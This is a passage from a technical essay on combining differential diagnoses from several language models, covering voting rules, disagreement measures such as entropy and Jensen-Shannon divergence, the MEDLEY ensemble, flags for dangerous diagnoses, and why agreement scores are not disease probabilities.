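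The agreement rate also depends on the length of the lists. If the clinic had asked for two diagnoses instead of three, pneumonia's rate would have been 67%. The size of the panel matters too. In *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI*, Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2025) gave synthetic cases to more than 30 models. They called a diagnosis "primary" if at least 30% of the models named it, "alternative" at 10% to 29% and "minority" below that. In a panel of three, a diagnosis that only one model names has a rate of 33%, so every candidate would be primary.

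The 1/rank score is a rule of thumb. No theory shows that a first place is worth exactly twice a second. Results from physicians suggest that the order matters but the exact weights don't make much difference. For Barnett and colleagues' groups of nine, top-three accuracy was 85.6% with 1/rank and 85.8% with 1/rank², which gives a second place only a quarter of a point. When they gave all places equal weight, the pooled first choice was right in 62.3% of cases, compared with 70.3% for 1/rank.

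Two other formulas are common. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis*, use a more general version of the score:

1 / (κ + rank)

With κ = 0, this is the ordinary 1/rank score. With κ = 60, a first place is worth 1/61 and a second place 1/62, so the order hardly matters. Pulmonary embolism would then have 33.7% of the points and pneumonia 33.3%. Jiang and colleagues used κ = 0 for one set of cases and 60 for another, so one value may not suit every task. *Social Chain of Thought* (2026) gives 3, 2 and 1 points for the first three places, which is called a Borda count. Pulmonary embolism would get 8 of the 18 points (44%) and pneumonia 6 (33%), almost the same as with 1/rank.

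With equal weights, pulmonary embolism and pneumonia tie at three votes each. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* describes a program that broke such ties by type of concept, then at random if any remained. Random tie-breaking does no harm in an average over 1,333 cases, but a clinic needs a fixed rule because otherwise the same lists could give different rankings on different days.

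### Giving some models more weight

If one model is much more accurate than the others, its vote can count for more. Zöller and colleagues learned these weights from cases with known answers. Every model starts with a weight of 1. After each case, each model that got it right gains

number of models that got it wrong / number of models

The rule rewards a model for right answers that the others missed. A model gains 4/5 if it is the only one of five to get a case right, and nothing if all five get it right. The researchers learned the weights on a fifth of their cases, about 427, and tested them on the rest. The weighted panels usually did better than equally weighted ones, but even equally weighted panels generally beat single models.

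Suppose model B has the best record and gets twice the weight of A or C. Pulmonary embolism then scores 1 + 2 × 1/2 + 1 = 3, and pneumonia 1/2 + 2 × 1 + 1/3 = 2.83. Pneumonia would move ahead only if B's weight were more than 2⅓ times that of each of the others. *Social Chain of Thought* caps each weight at twice the panel's median, so B's weight could not change the ranking here.

Some systems weight each model's vote by its self-reported confidence. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) groups the diagnoses from three models by their codes in DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, and multiplies each vote by the model's stated confidence. This brings back the problem of mismatched scales, since a model that always gives 95% has more influence than one that gives 70%, regardless of how often each is right.

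With enough solved cases, a program can learn a whole ranking method. Chen and colleagues trained one on about 34,000 rare-disease cases, using features such as how many models named each candidate, how high they ranked it and how confident they were. On 8,567 other cases, its first choice at the first visit was right 65.5% of the time, compared with 57.1% for GPT-5, the best single model. It also beat all the simple rules they tried, including Borda counts and 1/(60 + rank). Jiang and colleagues combined one language model's list with that of Phenomizer, an older program that compares a patient's findings with disease profiles. For each patient, a small network set the weights of the two lists using 39 features of the case, such as how much the lists overlapped. Across eight models, the share of cases with the right disease ranked first was 7.9 percentage points higher than with Phenomizer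 alone.

However, improving the ranking does not improve the measure of agreement. Chen and colleagues' program found the right diagnosis in 15.3% of the cases that at least ten of the 11 models had got wrong. At most one model had ranked that diagnosis first, so the program's first choice was right despite a first-place share close to zero. A clinic can use weights to order the list, but it should report agreement as a plain count. A doctor can check "two of three models" against the lists, whereas "70% of the weighted vote" might be the opinion of a single model. Clinics with few solved cases should keep the weights equal.

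### What pooling has achieved

The 1/rank score comes from the earlier work on physicians. *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (Barabucci, Shia and colleagues, 2024) applied it to four language models, now several generations old, using 200 of Barnett and colleagues' written cases. Each model gave five diagnoses, and the researchers kept the five candidates with the highest total scores. On average, a single model's list contained the right diagnosis in 59.0% of cases. The combined list contained it in 69.1% of cases for pairs of models, 75.3% for groups of three and 78.0% for all four.

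These averages overstate the benefit of pooling for a clinic that already uses the best model. GPT-4 alone reached 72.0%, while Cohere Command, the weakest of the four, reached 39.5%. The full panel gained 6 percentage points over GPT-4, or 12 cases out of 200. The other three models together reached 70.0%, slightly less than GPT-4 alone. The researchers also reused the synonym matching from Barnett and colleagues, so the right diagnosis may have had the same unfair advantage.

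Barabucci and colleagues attribute the gain to what they call the Anna Karenina principle, which is that many models share the same good answers, while a bad answer is specific to one model. A low-confidence flag relies on the same idea. The idea is only partly true, since models give the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict.

Zöller and colleagues took their much larger set of cases from the same online platform, which also supplied 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians. The panel of five models did better than 85% of the physicians on the cases that each physician had solved. Adding one physician's list still improved the accuracy of both single models and the whole panel. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over routine ones, so the researchers regard the gains from pooling as an upper limit on those to expect in practice.

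Like Barnett and colleagues, both projects measured how much pooling improved accuracy but did not establish whether disagreement marks the errors. Pooled accuracy alone cannot show this. Suppose that a panel's models agree in 50 of 100 cases, and that its pooled first choice is right in 80 of the 100. If it is right in 40 cases with agreement and 40 without, a flag based on disagreement is useless. If it is right in 49 with agreement and 31 without, the flag is very useful.

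Zöller and colleagues came closer to testing a flag by examining how often models and physicians missed the same diagnoses. Depending on the model, the list omitted the right diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases. In those cases, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, usually in first place, and a group of five physicians listed it 55% to 65% of the time. The models made up for physicians' misses less often, listing the right diagnosis in only 17% to 32% of the cases where a group of five physicians missed it.

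Two models also chose the same first diagnosis more often than a model and a physician did, and the gap was especially large when both answers were wrong. A physician and a model agreed less often when both were wrong than they did over all the cases, so their agreement is at least some evidence that the answer is right. A doctor who writes down her own first diagnosis before looking at the panel's list therefore adds a check that another model may not provide. Zöller and colleagues suggest studying a related procedure, in which a clinic asks for another doctor's opinion if the first doctor disagrees with the panel or is unsure.

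## Measuring divergence and attaching a low-confidence flag

After counting the votes, a clinic can attach two kinds of warning. A candidate flag marks one diagnosis that few models support, and the doctor may want to know why a model named it. A case flag marks a patient for whom the models' answers are scattered, which is a reason to distrust the whole ranking.

Suppose the clinic in the chest-pain example flags any candidate that fewer than half of the models list, and any case in which fewer than two thirds of the models share a first choice. Two of the three models put pulmonary embolism first, so the case gets no flag. Aortic dissection, pericarditis and heart attack each get a flag, because only one model listed each.

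The reverse can also happen. If all three models had listed pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and aortic dissection, but each had put a different one first, every candidate would have an agreement rate of 100% and none would get a flag. The case would get one, because no two models share a first choice. (Both cut-offs are arbitrary here; a clinic should set its own from past cases.)

### Share, gap and entropy

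The simplest measure for a whole case is the largest first-place share:

largest share = votes for the leading first choice / number of models

*Mirror-Consistency* (2024) applies the same fraction to repeated answers from one model and describes it as the most common measure of its kind. It ignores how the remaining votes fall, which the next two measures take into account:

gap = largest first-place share − second-largest first-place share

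entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

In the last formula, *p* is the share of models that put a given diagnosis first, calculated for each diagnosis that at least one model put first. The formula gives the Shannon entropy, a general measure of spread. It is 0 when all the models agree and reaches its maximum, log₂ of the number of models, when every model gives a different answer.

In the chest-pain example, the first-place shares are 2/3 for pulmonary embolism and 1/3 for pneumonia. The largest share is 0.67, the gap is 0.33 and the entropy is 0.92 bits, out of a possible 1.58. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) calculates entropy with natural logarithms. For five answers, the maximum is then 1.61 instead of 2.32 bits, so a clinic cannot copy a threshold from one scale to the other. Dividing the entropy by its maximum avoids this problem and gives 0.58 here.

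With three models the choice of measure makes no difference to the order of cases. Either all three agree, two agree or none do, and all three measures put these outcomes in the same order. With five models there are seven possible splits:

| Split of first choices | Largest share | Gap | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
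| 3–1–1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.37 |
| 2–2–1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.52 |
| 2–1–1–1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.92 |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.32 |

The measures rank 3–2 and 3–1–1 splits differently, although the largest share is 0.6 in both. The 3–2 split is more doubtful by the gap between the top two shares, because the second diagnosis is close behind the first, while the 3–1–1 split is more doubtful by entropy, because the answers are more scattered. Neither measure is right in general, but the gap is a good way to find cases like the 3–2 split, where a doctor may be able to order one test that separates the two diagnoses.

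In a panel of five models, ranking cases by entropy never reverses their ranking by the largest share of models giving the same answer; it only separates ties. In larger panels, the two rankings can disagree. For example, ten models split 5–5 have an entropy of 1.00 bit, while a 6–1–1–1–1 split has a higher entropy, 1.77 bits, even though more models agree on one answer.

*DISCOUQ* (Jiang, 2026) compared the vote share of the most common answer with entropy on 2,750 general questions, with five answers to each. The two performed almost equally, with an AUROC of 0.770 for vote share and 0.769 for entropy. A small panel may as well use vote share, which a doctor can check by counting.

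None of these measures can detect a doubt that is absent from the text the models read. In *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (2026), language models read reports of two heart tests, one a CT scan and the other an X-ray taken through a catheter. The researchers used a margin-based score to split the arteries into a more certain half and a less certain half. The less certain half contained 62.7% of the arteries that the model had misread and 48.5% of those it had read correctly. The same split was nearly useless for finding arteries on which the two tests disagreed. The less certain half contained 43.7% of these and 46.3% of the arteries on which the tests agreed. The reports were real, but the score did not come from a panel of models.

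### Grouping answers by meaning

Synonyms distort entropy just as they distort a vote count. Semantic entropy, the basis of the detector by Farquhar and colleagues, first groups answers that mean the same thing and then applies the formula to the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(group) log₂ *p*(group)

If a clinic has already mapped the names of diagnoses to codes, it can use the codes as groups. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) describes a method for differentials that doesn't need codes. The program generates several lists of diagnoses for one case, and a language-inference model scores whether one name implies another. The program puts two names in the same group if each implies the other, with a cut-off of 0.7. "Bacterial pneumonia" implies "pneumonia" but not the reverse, so the two should go in separate groups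 and count as disagreement. When the entropy exceeds a set threshold, the program sends the case for extra review before the user sees the diagnoses.

This version is flawed because it counts every name on every list. If three models return identical lists of three diagnoses, the nine names form three equal groups. Entropy is highest when the groups are equal, so dividing it by its maximum gives 1, the worst possible score, even though the models agree completely. The chest-pain lists, which differ, would score slightly better, at 0.91. A clinic should therefore calculate entropy from first choices only and use a separate measure to compare whole lists.

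An entropy of zero also needs checking. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) reports entropy for two diagnosis questions that the researchers ran 500 times in each set-up. In one set-up, GPT-5.5 gave the same diagnosis every time, but the researchers had fixed the program's conclusion beforehand and repeated only the step that put it into words. The zero therefore shows only that the wording was stable.

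### Comparing whole lists and probabilities

The overlap of two lists is the share of their diagnoses that appear on both:

overlap = diagnoses on both lists / diagnoses on either list

Each pair of chest-pain lists has two diagnoses in common out of four, an overlap of 0.5. This measure ignores order. To account for order, a program can calculate the proportion of diagnoses that two lists share in their first one, first two and first three places, then average the results. Models A and C share 1/1, 1/2 and 2/3, which average 0.72. A and B get 0.56, and B and C get 0.39. The three pairs average 0.56.

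Even when models agree on the leading diagnosis, their lower-ranked diagnoses vary a great deal, so overlap alone is a poor basis for flagging a case. In Chen and colleagues' rare-disease cases, two lists of five typically shared one or two diagnoses, an overlap of only 0.11 to 0.25. A strict threshold would therefore flag nearly every patient.

If each model supplies a probability for every candidate, a clinic can use Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities *P* and *Q* with their average *M*:

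JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

The divergence is 0 if the two sets are identical and at most 1 when measured in bits. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a symmetric, always finite extension of the older Kullback-Leibler divergence. The latter becomes infinite when one model gives some probability to a diagnosis and the other gives it none, which would happen constantly with short lists.

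In *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Multi-LLM Uncertainty Estimation*, Kruse, Afshar and colleagues (2025) measure disagreement in panels of models answering yes-or-no questions as the average divergence between each model and the panel's mean. They measure each model's indecision as the entropy of its probabilities. If two models each give pulmonary embolism a 50% chance, the mean is 50%, disagreement is 0 and average indecision is 1 bit. If one model gives 90% and the other 10%, the mean is still 50%, but disagreement rises to 0.15 and average indecision falls to 0.47 bits. The notes may be inconclusive in the first case, but in the second at least one model is badly wrong about the patient.

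Kruse and colleagues obtained the probabilities by asking each model ten times and taking the proportion of yes answers, which requires ten times as many queries as a vote. If each model answers only once, the divergence can be calculated only from the first-place shares, and a clinic gains little by using it instead of entropy.

Their tests used four open models and included real hospital records. The program starts with the most confident prediction and adds others until they disagree too much, then averages those it has chosen. When predicting whether a patient would stay at least three days, it reached an AUROC of 0.615, compared with 0.578 for the best single model and 0.539 for the plain average of all of them. For deaths in hospital, it barely beat the plain average (0.598 against 0.595), and one model alone reached 0.680 when the researchers used another method to read its probabilities.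 These AUROCs measure how well the panel predicted the outcome, but they don't show whether divergence was higher when the panel was wrong.

The program also stops before it adds a model that disagrees too much. This may improve a prediction, but it removes the disagreement that a low-confidence flag depends on. A clinic should therefore calculate divergence over the whole panel before excluding any model.

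Variation in models' scores on a case cannot serve as a low-confidence flag. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) plots this variation across ten models for each of 300 hospital cases. Calculating the scores requires comparing each model's answer with an expert panel's diagnosis, which a clinic does not have for a new patient. Similar scores also do not mean that the models agree, because ten models with ten different wrong diagnoses would all score badly.

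### Why the models disagree

How far a doctor should trust the majority in a 3–2 split depends on the dissenting models' reasoning, which may be weak or may include a finding that the other three missed. Jiang's method, DiscoUQ, is designed to distinguish these cases.

It gives each question to five copies of one open model, Qwen3.5-27B, with different instructions, such as to reason systematically or to play devil's advocate. When the vote is split, the same model reads all five arguments and rates them on six features:

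- how much evidence the two sides share
- how much new information the minority brings
- how sound the minority's argument is
- how certain the majority's language is
- how complex the reasoning is
- whether the two sides part early, midway or only at the conclusion

Jiang then trained a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several scores into a probability, to combine the ratings with the vote share, using questions with known answers. It raised the AUROC from 0.770 to 0.802 and cut the calibration error from 0.084 to 0.036. On exam questions from MMLU, some of them in professional medicine, it could leave 65.6% of answers unflagged while keeping them 95% accurate, whereas the vote share alone could leave 40.4% unflagged.

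The clearest sign that a majority was right was that the two sides shared evidence and split late. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the majority was right in 60.3% of 116 such cases. It was right in only 25% of cases where the two sides shared little evidence, but there were just eight of those.

A gain of 0.03 in AUROC is small for a method that needs an extra model call for every split vote. Using different models may help more. When Jiang replaced two of the five copies with a Llama model, the AUROC of the plain vote on TruthfulQA rose from 0.798 to 0.881, above the 0.867 that the six features had achieved with identical copies. On the yes-or-no questions, the features still did better (0.706 against 0.675). These results may not carry over to open diagnosis, because all the questions had fixed answers to choose from and a copy told to play devil's advocate will sometimes disagree only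 because of that instruction.

A clinic can use the idea without the regression by showing the doctor the reason given for the minority answer. For example, model C may have listed aortic dissection because the notes record different blood pressures in the patient's two arms, a known sign of the condition. If models A and B don't mention the blood pressures, the doctor has good reason to look again.

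### MEDLEY

MEDLEY is a design for preserving disagreement among models instead of merging their answers into one. *Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2026) describes a demonstration with more than 30 models and 12 synthetic cases. The project's website, *Medical AI Ensemble System*, lists models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, which are now several generations old.

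Every model receives the same written case and returns diagnoses, ICD-10 codes and confidence scores. The program sorts the diagnoses by agreement rate into the three tiers mentioned earlier. With 31 models, they work out as follows:

| Tier | Agreement rate | Models out of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | 30% or more | 10 or more |
| Alternative | 10% to 29% | 4 to 9 |
| Minority | under 10% | 1 to 3 |

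One of the models, by default Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then writes the combined report, which keeps all three tiers and records which models suggested each diagnosis. The minority label in effect flags an individual diagnosis as low-confidence. For the whole case, the report gives a consensus percentage for the leading diagnosis.

Consensus ranged from 48% for a case of dementia with Lewy bodies to 95% for two others. Abtahi and colleagues also found that cases with less consensus produced more alternative diagnoses, with an average of 32 when consensus was below 60% and four when it was above 80%. But their table has only two cases below 60%, one of IgA nephropathy (a kidney disease) with 58 alternatives and the Lewy body case with three. Ten of the 12 cases had three or four alternatives regardless of consensus, so the evidence for this pattern is weak.

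The researchers present all these figures as descriptive and did not assess accuracy, safety or usefulness. In Karolinska Institutet's interview *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026), Abtahi calls the results observations from synthetic cases and "not validated clinical findings". In their 2025 preprint, Abtahi and colleagues had taken the models' cautious phrases as a sign of proper calibration, but they dropped this claim from the published version. The article does not support the slogan "Diversity drives accuracy", which is still on the website.

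The table of cases also contains a puzzle. In several rows, the diagnosis with the most support is not the disease in the case's title:

| Case title | Leading diagnosis | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcoidosis | Congestive heart failure | 95% |
| Behçet's disease | Deep vein thrombosis | 95% |
| Wilson's disease | Post-traumatic stress disorder | 90% |
| Haemochromatosis | Atrial fibrillation | 85% |
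| Autoimmune encephalitis | G6PD deficiency with haemolytic anaemia | 85% |

These are all the cases with a consensus above 80%. In the five cases where the title and the leading diagnosis clearly match, consensus was between 48% and 75%. If the titles are the intended answers, consensus was highest in cases where the leading diagnosis was wrong.

That reading may be mistaken. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, can damage the heart, Behçet's disease can cause blood clots, and haemochromatosis, an overload of iron, can disturb the heart's rhythm. In those cases the models may have named a complication that the patient had. This explanation fits Wilson's disease less well, because although the buildup of copper in the body can cause psychiatric symptoms, post-traumatic stress disorder follows a traumatic event. The table gives codes for both the title and the leading diagnosis, which fits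 either reading. Abtahi and colleagues never state the intended diagnoses in the article, so only the separate case reports could show whether the consensus missed them.

Even on the more charitable interpretation, the percentage would mislead a doctor who took it as confidence in a complete diagnosis. Treating only the heart failure would leave the sarcoidosis untreated.

### Diagnoses that are dangerous to miss

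An agreement rate measures how many models named a disease, not how dangerous the disease would be to miss. Only model C listed aortic dissection, and not in first place. Of all the diagnoses on the three lists, it may still be the most dangerous to miss, because it can kill within hours and the blood thinners that treat the leading candidate could make it worse.

Whether to investigate a diagnosis depends on its probability *p* and on the harm of each possible mistake. Further tests are worthwhile if

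*p* × harm of missing it > (1 − *p*) × harm of an unnecessary test

Two diagnoses with the same agreement rate and the same low-confidence flag can call for opposite decisions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that aortic dissection and pericarditis each get one vote and each have a 2% chance of being present. Testing is worthwhile if this chance, multiplied by how many times worse a missed diagnosis is than an unnecessary test, exceeds the 0.98 probability that the disease is absent. If missing aortic dissection would be 200 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the product is 4, so the doctor should order the scan. If missing pericarditis would be only ten times as bad as an unnecessary test, the product is 0.2, so testing is not worthwhile.

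MEDLEY's proposed display could hide a dangerous diagnosis that only one model found. In the default view that Abtahi describes to Karolinska Institutet, the doctor sees the consensus and a summary of the uncertainty, and has to expand the display to see anything else. The aim is sensible, since nobody can usefully read 58 alternatives for every patient. But a busy doctor is least likely to expand the display when consensus is high, and would then miss the diagnosis.

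A clinic can keep the display short without this risk if it separates support from importance:

1. Senior clinicians write a list of dangerous diagnoses for each common complaint. For chest pain it would include aortic dissection, pulmonary embolism and heart attack.
2. If even one model names a diagnosis on that list, it stays in the default view, with its vote count and the model's reason beside it.
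3. A low-confidence flag never removes such a diagnosis or moves it out of view. Only the doctor can dismiss it, with a recorded reason such as a normal scan.
4. The clinic asks every model a separate question about which dangerous conditions the doctor should rule out. A list limited to three places can leave out a disease that the model would have ranked fourth.
5. The display also includes dangerous diagnoses that no model named, as a short checklist, because silence from the whole panel does not rule them out.

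For the patient with chest pain, aortic dissection and heart attack would stay in the default view, each marked "1 of 3 models". Pericarditis, also suggested by only one model, could move to the expandable section. The clinicians' list has to stay short, or the warnings will become so common that doctors ignore them.

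## Why an agreement score is not a probability

A doctor who sees "67%" beside a diagnosis will probably take it as a 67% chance that the patient has the disease. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a diagnostic program whose designers expected this misreading. The program's percentages had a calibration error of 0.275, so its screen puts the diagnoses in rank order with a bar beside each one and doesn't use a percentage as the main signal. An agreement score has the same problem, because a reader could take it for any of three quantities:

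| Quantity | In the chest-pain example | What a clinic needs to know it |
|---|---|---|
| First-place share | Two of three models put pulmonary embolism first | The models' lists |
| Accuracy at that share | How often the leading diagnosis is right when two of three models agree on it | Past cases with known diagnoses |
| Disease probability | The chance that this patient has a pulmonary embolism | Her findings, and how common the disease is among similar patients |

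Accuracy at a given share of agreement is an average over all patients with that share, whatever their leading diagnosis. Suppose, using invented numbers, that four of five models agree in 90 cases and the leading diagnosis is correct in 63 (70%). In 70 of these cases the leading diagnosis is a common disease, and it is correct in 59 (84%). In the other 20 it is a rare disease, and it is correct in four (20%). A doctor given the 70% average would have too little confidence in the diagnosis of the common disease and too much in that of the rare one.

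Agreement rates do not add up like the probabilities of competing explanations, which cannot total more than 100%. The rates for the five chest-pain candidates total 300% because each of the three models listed three diagnoses. If each had listed five, the total would be 500%. Disease probabilities can also total more than 100%, since a patient may have both pneumonia and a pulmonary embolism, but that total does not depend on the length of the models' lists. First-place shares look more like probabilities because they total 100%, but they only measure the share of models that ranked each diagnosis first.

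### How common the disease is

The chance that a patient has a disease depends on how common it is among similar patients, as well as on her own findings. Doctors call the chance before a test the pre-test probability. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* works through the case of a suspected fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. The patient has a 5% chance of a fracture before a CT scan. The scan detects 85% of fractures and is negative in 75% of patients without one. Out of 1,000 such patients, about 43 of the 50 with a fracture and 238 of the 950 without one test positive. A positive scan therefore raises the chance of a fracture only to about 15%.

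The same arithmetic applies to votes. Suppose that five models each say whether a patient has a pulmonary embolism, that each is right 80% of the time whether or not she has one, and that their errors are unrelated. Four say yes and one says no. This vote is 64 times as likely if she has the disease as if she doesn't:

(0.8⁴ × 0.2) / (0.2⁴ × 0.8) = 64

The patient's probability of having a pulmonary embolism is 98% if half of similar patients have one and 39% if 1% do, even though 80% of the models answer yes in both cases.

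Models are trained on text about which diseases are common, so their votes already reflect prevalence to some extent. The clinic cannot tell how much, and the figures in the medical literature may not fit its own patients. An early test also suggests that models can be consistently wrong about these probabilities. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) compared 100 answers from GPT-4 with those of 553 clinicians. In a pneumonia case, the reference probability before testing was 25% to 42%. GPT-4's median answer was 72%, and half of its answers lay between 69% and 78%, so its answers were consistent but about twice as high as they should have been. The clinicians did worse, with a median of 80%.

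Some newer programs handle prevalence separately. *ProbMedTOD* (2026) asks a model how many adults per million currently have a disease and, in a separate prompt, how often people with the disease have each symptom. A program can then combine the two, although the rate among all adults is a poor estimate of the rate among people who come to a clinic with chest pain. *MoBayes* (2026) also calculates probabilities outside the language model. On 49 diseases, it performed about equally well on common and rare ones, while GPT-5.4 alone did much worse on the rare ones.

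### Can a panel stand in for a sample of opinions?

The share of models that rank a disease first would be a correct estimate of its probability if each model chose its diagnosis at random, in proportion to how likely each disease was. A disease with a 70% chance would then get 70% of the votes on average. There is also a reasonable case for reading the share as a rough probability. Different companies trained the models, and each model reads all of the patient's notes and interprets them defensibly. Competent readers should agree when the notes point clearly to one disease and split when the notes are ambiguous. Doctors ask for second opinions on the same reasoning.

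A model asked for the most likely diagnosis gives the one it ranks first, even if another is nearly as likely. Suppose that the notes make pulmonary embolism 60% likely and pneumonia 40% likely. Five models that assessed these probabilities correctly would all answer pulmonary embolism, so agreement would be 100% although the probability is only 60%. The agreement score measures whether the models reach the same conclusion, not how strongly the notes support it.

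The models are not independent random draws, because a clinic picks a few models that learned from overlapping text, whereas a pollster picks people at random from a defined population. Even if five opinions were drawn at random and four were in favour, the 95% confidence interval for the share in favour in the wider population would run from 38% to 96%. Errors that the models share reduce the effective number of votes below five.

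Agreement still has some value as evidence, but converting a vote into a probability requires an estimate of how often the models are right and how often they are wrong on the same cases.

### A model of agreement

*LLMs as a Jury*, by Ning Liu, gives such an account using three measurements. Mean accuracy *a* is the average share of questions the models get right. Error correlation *r* is the same quantity that reduces the effective number of votes. The shared-wrong-answer rate *s* is the chance that a mistaken model gives the one wrong answer that other mistaken models tend to give.

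The derivation starts from the idea that some questions are harder than others. On any one question, every model has the same chance *p* of being right, and the models answer independently. Across questions, *p* varies around the mean *a* according to a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The more *p* varies, the more often the models fail on the same questions. A constant *k* sets the amount of variation so that the errors have correlation *r*:

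*k* = 1/*r* − 1

The chance that all *M* models are wrong is then a product of *M* fractions, with *j* running from 0 to *M* − 1:

chance that all err = product of [(1 − *a*)*k* + *j*] / (*k* + *j*)

For the panel to be unanimous, all the models must also give the shared wrong answer:

unanimous error = *s*ᴹ × chance that all err

Take four models with *a* = 0.8. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. With *r* = 0.3, *k* is 2.33 and the product is

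0.20 × 0.44 × 0.57 × 0.65 = 0.033

This is about 20 times higher. The fractions rise because a wrong answer from one model means the question is probably hard. The first model has a 20% chance of being wrong, but if it is wrong, the second model's chance of error rises to 44%, and so on. A correlation of 0.3 is optimistic, since Liu measured an average of 0.47 for models from different families and 0.68 for repeated answers from one model. At those values, the chance that all four answers are wrong is 0.064 and 0.112, respectively.

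Multiplying by *s*⁴ gives the chance of a unanimous wrong answer. Two wrong models match with probability *s*², so the 60% match rate that Kim and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions corresponds to *s* = 0.77 and *s*⁴ = 0.36. That chance is then 0.033 × 0.36, or about 0.012.

The same formula, with *a* in place of 1 − *a*, gives the chance that all four models are right. Dividing this by the chance of any unanimous answer gives the accuracy at a unanimous vote. The table keeps *r* at 0.3 and *s*⁴ at 0.36 and changes only the models' accuracy:

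| Mean accuracy *a* | All four right | All four give the same wrong answer | Accuracy when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 56% | 1.2% | 98% |
| 0.65 | 34% | 3.2% | 91% |
| 0.50 | 19% | 6.7% | 74% |

A clinic that displayed the first-place share would show 100% in every row. The lowest row matters most for diagnosis because a panel that does well on typical patients may be right only half the time on difficult ones.

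### How well the model fits

Liu tested these predictions on five sets of mathematics questions, the science set GPQA and the broader MMLU-Pro, none of which consists of patient cases. The predicted accuracy of the panel's leading answer was off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and the predicted rate of unanimous error by 0.9 points.

The good fit also comes from a more detailed version of the formula, which replaces *s*ᴹ with a sum over up to six common wrong answers, each with its own rate. With a single *s*, the formula predicted unanimous errors on 41.1% of MMLU-Pro questions, but the actual figure was 14.3%. These questions have up to ten options, so the models' errors can cluster on several different wrong answers. Even the detailed version overestimated accuracy on the hardest mathematics set, predicting 53.1% when the panel reached 43.3%.

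The same agreement score can correspond to very different accuracy. When a panel of four models was unanimous, it was right 99.5% of the time on one mathematics set, 92.5% on a harder one, 76.9% on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. The models and the vote were the same throughout. The GPQA figure covers only about 26 questions, and two of the six unanimous errors there were correct answers that the grading program rejected because of their format.

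A more accurate panel does not always give a better warning that an answer is wrong. On 30 competition problems, a mixed panel of models gave more right answers than one model asked repeatedly, but agreement among the single model's answers separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement across models, by 0.10 to 0.13 in AUROC. That is a small set, and Hamidieh and colleagues found an advantage for mixing models across ten tasks.

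### High agreement and low accuracy

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) studied repeated sampling on a much larger scale, analysing 265,000 answers from three sizes of GPT-4.1, a model family from 2025. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected the answers, asking each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA, which has four options per question, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers.

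Agreement predicted accuracy only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. The full-size GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on GPQA. In 77% of the results, at least 80% of its answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those results. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate (52% against 48%), so a clinic that treated self-consistency as a probability would have trusted the less accurate model more.

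Part of the agreement came from the position of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content only 35% of the time. Position should cause less false agreement in a clinic if the model writes its own diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, and some of the GPQA answer keys may be wrong. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with dated model versions, and GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini but not more accurate. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step reduced the share of wrong answers at high agreement to 28%. Newer models normally reason before they answer, so the 48% figure should not be assumed to apply to them.

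A smaller check on newer Claude models suggests the problem persists. Ding asked three of them 48 GPQA questions ten times each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. At that level of agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong 43% of the time. Sonnet, which is cheaper than Opus, was less consistent but slightly more accurate.

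Models from different companies shared some of these mistakes. When GPT-4.1 and Sonnet both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases (71%), against an expected 38%. GPT-4.1 and Opus did so in 6 of 12 cases (50%), against an expected 27%, a difference that chance could explain. These samples are small, but the results are consistent with the larger measurements of shared error.

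### Token probabilities and pre-test probabilities

Clinics might also mistake a model's token probabilities for disease probabilities. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so a researcher can ask "Does the patient have sepsis?" and read off the probability of "Yes".

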